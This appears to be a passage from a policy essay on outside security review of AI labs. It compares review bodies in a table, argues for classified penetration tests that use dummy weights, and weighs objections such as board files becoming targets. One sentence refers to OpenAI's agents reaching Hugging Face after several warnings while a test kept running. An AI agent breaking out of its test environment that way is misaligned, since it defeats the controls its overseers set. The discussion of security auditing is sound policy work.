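|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cyber board | Serious incidents that officials chose | Voluntary | Yes, among its members | Weak | Yes | No system |
| Markey's board | Agents' hacks, near misses and systemic weaknesses | Subpoenas | Technical staff; clearances – | Fixed terms and members from both parties | – | – |
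| ROOT CAUSE board | Incidents | – | – | Inside CISA | – | – |
| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year | Audit duty backed by fines | – | The lab hires a licensed auditor | Results go to CAISI | Repeat audits and fines |
| Brundage and colleagues | Schedule, major changes and incidents | Deep, including interviews | Broad expertise; clearances – | Strict rules, but payment is unsettled | Summary or redacted report | Findings expire |
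| RAND's government standards | Registration, then regular checks | Inspections and attack tests | Government testers | Under the Commerce Department | Failures to comply | Repair orders and penalties |
| Anthropic's proposal | Regular reviews | Unredacted reports, models and questions | – | Certified evaluators, perhaps assigned at random | Evaluator's own review | Agency can seek fines |
| METR's 2026 reviews | The lab's agreement | Broad within agreed limits | AI researchers | No fee for the OpenAI review; labs set terms | Yes, with redactions | No power to require changes |

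RAND's government standards come closest to what is needed on access and follow-up, but a Commerce Secretary might protect a favoured company or punish an unpopular one. Markey's board is better protected from politicians but has the wrong scope for reviewing a theft of weights. The private audits could start soonest, because a lab can agree to one without waiting for Congress, but they would be the easiest for a reluctant lab to refuse.

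### The case for classified testing

An inspector can confirm that a lab limits outbound traffic, but testing whether a leading intelligence service could get around that limit requires people who know how such services operate. The strongest argument for involving agencies like the NSA is that they carry out these operations themselves and study foreign ones. They could try combinations of methods that a commercial testing firm has never seen, without making those methods public.

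Mitch and colleagues thought that giving developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting would be useful even without a full compliance regime. A lab could therefore volunteer for a classified test now. The lab and the testing agency would need to agree on limits, such as using a dummy file in place of real weights and leaving live services alone. The agency could then try to move the dummy file out to see whether the alarms worked and whether anyone responded.

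A successful break-in would be very strong evidence that the lab was not ready, but a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence of readiness, since real spies have years, can recruit employees and do not follow the rules of a test. The result would also depend on how hard the agency tried. It might hold back its best zero-days, because using one in a test could reveal it.

The agency might prefer to keep a flaw in widely used software secret for espionage instead of telling the lab how to fix it. Foreign customers might also suspect that a test had left the US government with a way in. An independent board could reduce these problems by approving the test's rules, having a few cleared members watch, and checking the repairs. It could then publish the date, the general scope, whether the testers reached the dummy weights, and whether a second test succeeded after the repairs. A lab would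 find it hard to dismiss the result as the work of outsiders who had never seen its systems.

### Objections to outside review

A review after a theft largely comes too late for the stolen model, but it may still help protect the lab's next model and competitors with the same weakness. A board that can act only after a confirmed theft loses most of its value, which is why reviews of near misses and scheduled checks are so important. There were several warnings before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, and an outsider with the right to investigate the first might have asked why the test was still running.

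A board could also become a target. Its files might contain network plans, lists of employees with access and descriptions of unrepaired flaws from several labs, so a spy could steal them from the board instead of attacking each lab. Keeping the files in a government department would not guarantee their safety. In October 2026 a leak at the Department of Homeland Security exposed staff contact details and sensitive job information, according to Nextgov/FCW.

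Outside reviewers can best protect a lab's secrets by collecting less information. They can work on the lab's premises, leave the records there and take away only their findings. They never need a copy of the weights. Anthropic would also require evaluators to protect sensitive access in proportion to the damage that its misuse could do. Some risk remains because reviewers remember what they see, so a small team is safer than a large one.

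Publishing weaknesses can also help attackers, an objection that is strongest for flaws that take years to fix, such as a missing feature in a chip. A board can wait until an ordinary software bug is repaired before describing it, but it cannot wait years to tell the public that a lab is vulnerable to states. It could publish that conclusion and the class of attacker while withholding how the attack would work. Anthropic has already admitted that it cannot stop the most capable states, and a foreign intelligence service could learn almost nothing useful from that admission. Singapore's inquiry left out the flaws that the SingHealth hackers had used but still published a detailed account of who had failed to report them.

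The government also has a conflict of interest because it is a customer. Officials who depend on a lab's models may not want to hear that the lab is insecure, or they may use a review to pressure a supplier during a dispute. Markey's fixed terms and limit on party membership would help, although President Trump's removal of an NTSB member in 2025 shows that formal protection can fail. Keeping reviewers apart from the officials who buy AI services would also help.

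The US government got free security logs for its agencies partly because Microsoft wanted to keep it as a customer. Mitch and colleagues would use the same buying power to make security a condition of federal contracts. A lab could avoid that condition by not selling to the government, so this works best alongside a law that covers all labs.

Finally, labs may tell a no-fault body more than they would tell a regulator. An engineer who expects a fine or a lawsuit will speak through a lawyer, and SingHealth's incident manager kept quiet because he feared trouble from his own bosses. Yet a body with no power over a lab may hear only what the lab wants to share, as METR's experience suggests. The answer is to separate investigation from enforcement. Investigators could promise that candid statements will not become evidence in court, while a regulator enforces the duty to report, preserve logs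 and let the investigators in. Moran's bill gives both jobs to one department, so a lab would have to trust that the officials who received its report would not pass what they learned to colleagues preparing a fine.
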